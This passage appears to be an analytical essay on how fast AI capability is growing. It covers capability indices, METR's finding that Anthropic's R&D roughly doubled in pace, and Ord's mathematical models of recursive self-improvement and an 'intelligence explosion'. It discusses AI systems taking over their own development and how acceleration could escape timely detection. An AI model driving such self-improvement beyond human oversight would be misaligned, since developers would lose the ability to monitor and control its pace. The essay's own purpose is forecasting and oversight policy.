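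AI has measures of all three kinds. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which the best models have gained a fairly steady number of points a year for long stretches. Time horizons grow by doubling, and scores on any single test stop at 100%. The trends in the index and in time horizons can easily be consistent. If each additional index point multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, a steady gain in points means exponential growth in hours. Forecasters use this relationship to convert one into the other.

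Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer, so one more point on a test may be a large improvement or a trivial one. *General capability* notes that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding at all would be transformative, and succeeding more often would only be a bonus. If so, test scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, so they can't show whether capability itself is accelerating.

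This argument is right about the shape of the curve, and it undermines the June 2025 inflection point, which exists only if each additional hour of task length counts as the same amount of progress. It matters less for the questions most people have about AI. The date when a model first completes a month-long task is the same on every scale, and if models stopped improving, every chart would go flat. Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by predicting dates for particular achievements instead of the shape of a curve.

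Progress also differs between kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster growth on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and reinforcement learning is easy to apply there because computers can check the answers. The researchers warned that other abilities may not have sped up.

### Shorter tasks at work

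In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models in September 2026, that length was an estimated 26.7 hours, based on Epoch AI's index. Naam calculated that this was 133 times the figure inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure inside Google (about 9 minutes).

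METR would expect a gap in this direction, because it has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of a computer checking part of it. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Despite the gap, horizons could still be growing at the same rate on both kinds of task. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, horizons on ordinary research work would be a little over two years behind those on the test tasks.

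Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extended METR trend. If that continues, growth on tests will become a worse and worse indicator of growth in useful work. But this evidence covers only four months at one company. His critics have also pointed out that some of the tasks people give to AI may be impossible, and better models would not raise the success rate on those.

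### Who forecast AI best?

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Things they said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to 18 months.

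Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems taking over their own development within two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. They also expected slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers to hold progress back, unless AI systems made up for it by doing the research themselves.

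Todd's results cover a single period in which progress sped up, so they can't show that the same people will underestimate progress next time. His own record is informative because he predicted the causes of progress separately from the test scores. In March 2025 he predicted that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: training on more data, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and better software for running them as agents. All four have so far. But his estimates of what a continuation of the trend would mean for particular tests were far too low. He expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94% by September.

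## AI systems that help to build their successors

People designed every generation of clocks, chips and solar panels, and it took a growing number of researchers to keep chips improving exponentially. AI developers now use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next systems, so AI does part of the work of improving AI. A better system might improve its successor by a larger proportion or in less time. The gain per generation and the time per generation, which are constant in the fixed-proportion argument, could then change.

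The British mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, and often use the term even when people still do most of the work. In August 2026 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published an analysis of how fast such a process could grow and what would stop it.

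### When capability speeds up its own growth

Let A be the capability of the best AI system. Most models of recursive self-improvement use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant and r, like φ in Jones's equation for ideas, describes how strongly capability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

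| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years for five doublings | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 11.2 | As the square of time |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 3.9 | Infinite after 7.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | Infinite after 2 years |

If r is 2, the equation is almost exactly the one that von Foerster fitted to world population. A small change in r has little effect on the first few doublings but a large effect in the long run.

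Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use the equation with r above 1 mean that it could describe much of the rise better than an exponential does. Some factor that the formula leaves out must start to limit growth before the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

### Improvement in rounds

In the equation, every improvement, however small, immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help them. Improvement therefore comes in rounds, each lasting one generation time.

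If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability on that date is also finite. With r equal to 2, for example, the equation makes A infinite at a finite date, but the same rule applied in rounds of fixed length gives double exponential growth, in which the number of digits in A roughly doubles each round.

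Ord proved that growth in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date only if it meets two conditions:

1. The lengths of all the rounds, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without bound.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes half a year, and so on. The rounds add up to

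2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and computers would become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. Solomonoff's example meets both conditions, but only on paper, since nobody can build a new generation of chips in a day.

Rounds can keep getting shorter and still fail the first condition. If the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the nth 12/n, their total time grows without limit. If the nth round instead takes 12/n² months, all the rounds together take less than 20 months. Larger gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Capability can still grow enormously without reaching infinity. With rounds of 12/n months and a gain of 50% in each, 82 rounds fit into the first five years and multiply capability by about 275 trillion.

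### A minimum length for each round

Suppose that each round improves capability by 50% and the first round takes 12 months. If every round takes 12 months, capability rises 1.5⁵ = 7.6-fold in five years. If each round is instead 20% shorter than the last, the total length of all the rounds is

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

so infinitely many rounds fit into the same five years. Now suppose that no round can be shorter than three months. The first seven rounds still shorten as before and end after about 47 months. From then on each takes three months, so 11 rounds fit into five years and capability rises 86-fold. The table gives capability as a multiple of its starting level.

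| Months | Constant rounds | 20% shorter each time, at least 3 months | 20% shorter each time, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 48 | 5.1 | 17 | 17 |
| 60 | 7.6 | 86 | Infinite |
| 72 | 11 | 438 | – |

With the minimum, growth becomes exponential again after the seventh round, at about fivefold a year instead of the original 1.5-fold. The last two columns are identical for the first four years, so an observer in month 48 could see that growth was speeding up but could not tell from the curve whether it was about to become exponential again.

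Progress also depends on how much each round improves capability. If each round were 20% shorter than the last, with no minimum length, but the gain halved each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, infinitely many rounds would finish within five years, but capability would end up at only 2.4 times its starting level.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can make rounds of improvement arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the whole. Better methods for training a new model take months to produce results, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fast kinds of improvement would soon run out if the slow ones stopped.

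Faster progress would shorten the optimal training run somewhat, but only to 4.8 months if algorithms improved ninefold a year, which is far from the endless halving that Solomonoff described.

### Faster growth, then a ceiling

Ord expects that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially, as it has so far. As AI systems take over more of the work, each round of development takes less time and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling, which makes the fast exponential phase the lower part of an S-curve.

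Ord lists several ceilings that could end the last phase.

| Ceiling | Why growth would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it is slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limit |
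| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may be far from the best use of the same compute |
| Training data | Some knowledge is missing from any data that developers can collect in time |
| The starting system | The first AI systems may have flaws that halt the process early |

Only the first two are limits on what any technology could do. The next two resemble the limit on propellers, which jets removed, so growth might resume after a pause if researchers found a replacement. Discussions of intelligence explosions often assume that growth would continue to the first ceiling, but Ord warns that it could stop well below that. *From AGI to ASI* also expects obstacles to turn growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, but says nobody knows when they will begin to slow growth.

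Some measures could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Suppose engineers measure an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at one kind of task, this time would be infinite. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean complete reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

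### Is r greater than 1?

Growth can speed up only if better AI systems help research by more than enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of new discoveries. Tom Davidson and colleagues, whose model Ord describes, start from Jones's equation for research, dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b), in which L is the number of researchers. They let A be the efficiency of AI software and suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people. If developers run these systems on an amount of compute C, the research labour is L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

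dA/dt = δC^a A^(1+a−b)

so r = 1 + a − b. Growth is super-exponential if a is greater than b, even if the amount of compute never changes.

Past growth gives a way to estimate this. Jones's equation implies that b = an/g, where g is the growth rate of a technology and n the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Therefore

r = 1 + a(1 − n/g)

and r is above 1 whenever the technology has grown faster than its research effort. With a equal to 1, the growth rates in the section on transistors put r at about 1.8 for chips and slightly below zero for the American economy.

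Whether r is above 1 for AI software depends on what counts as research effort. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make compute about three times as effective each year. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly, which would put r above 1 if research effort meant only the number of researchers. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and OpenAI's total compute had been growing about fourfold a year. If experiments matter much more than people, research effort has grown faster than the software has improved, and r is below 1.

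For this reason, researchers at Epoch AI have been more sceptical than Davidson that automated research alone could cause an explosion. Suppose labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI systems multiply the labour while the number of experiments stays fixed, r falls to 1 + a/2 − b. When a is 1 and b is 0.6, r falls from 1.4 to 0.9, so growth is slower than exponential instead of explosive.

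A good counterargument is that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments, which raises r again. How much this helps depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can trust a new method only after testing it in a training run as large as the latest one, better software helps them little, and they have to wait for factories to make more chips, which AI systems that write software cannot speed up much.

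The limit is stricter if one kind of work cannot replace another at all. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in a July 2026 essay that the output of researchers could more than double without doubling overall progress, because progress also depends on compute. A commenter on the essay made a similar argument about coding. If half of a researcher's time goes to other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding can only double the amount of code, which is the same kind of limit that Amdahl's law describes for processors.

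I find no way in these equations to settle r from a short run of data, and neither does Ord.

Whether growth reaches infinity depends on how the process behaves at levels of capability that nobody has yet seen. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than exponential but always finite, although many people would conclude from the first three months that it was heading for infinity.

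### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

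The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
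| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept improving at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument harder to believe.

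METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The evidence is mostly secret because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers.

The index measures progress per year, so a doubled pace could come from rounds half as long or from twice the gain per round. METR's estimate compares one period with another, so it fits either a single step up to a faster exponential or a pace that is still rising, as in the second of Ord's phases.

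### How much more research does a doubling take?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to the amount of extra research labour behind it. Suppose that half of AI progress normally comes from more training compute and half from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double:

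½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If labour and experiments matter equally for software, improving it three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra first estimated four to nine times as much, then raised her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her revised estimate.

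By her reasoning, AI's contribution may already be large, but it would be hard to keep accelerating. The next table extends the calculation but leaves out the extra allowance for discoveries getting harder.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

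More efficient AI systems could perhaps supply 49 times the labour, since developers can run many copies of them. But the calculation also implies that the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra nevertheless thought that the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a simple extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic redacted the details. METR also reported that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training.

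### Tasks completed and work led by AI

In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

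These figures measure how much work researchers can hand over. They don't show that rounds are getting shorter or gains larger, though they make both more plausible. If agents checked training runs instantly but people still had to write the difficult code, the time spent writing that code would determine how long a round takes. OpenAI warned in September, in an earlier report with the same main title, that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

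Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced an estimate of the share of the company's research that AI systems lead, meaning that they do most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work entirely on its own. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude investigate how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated how automated they were.

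The share of work done by Claude also does not measure how long a round takes or how much improvement it brings. If the 26% that Claude did had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people had to supervise it.

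The share is also hard to extrapolate. If the February figure is treated as 1%, a straight line reaches 51% in February 2027 and a logistic curve reaches 92%. An exponential would have passed 100% in November 2026.

### Recognising acceleration in time

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which is reached when one year brings as much progress as two years did before, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part. In August the company said the available signs pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

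On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's warnings to investors changed. In October the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they reveal a change in the pace of research only after the research is done.

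Forecasters outside the company had expected less. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

If the pace of progress stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring as much progress as six years did before. If it doubles again every year, to 4, 8 and 16 times the old rate, they will bring 28 years' worth. People could also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

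Ord suggests requiring the leading developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Neither OpenAI's measures nor Anthropic's include generation times. Release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can release several models built on the same initial training, or use a finished model internally for months before releasing it.
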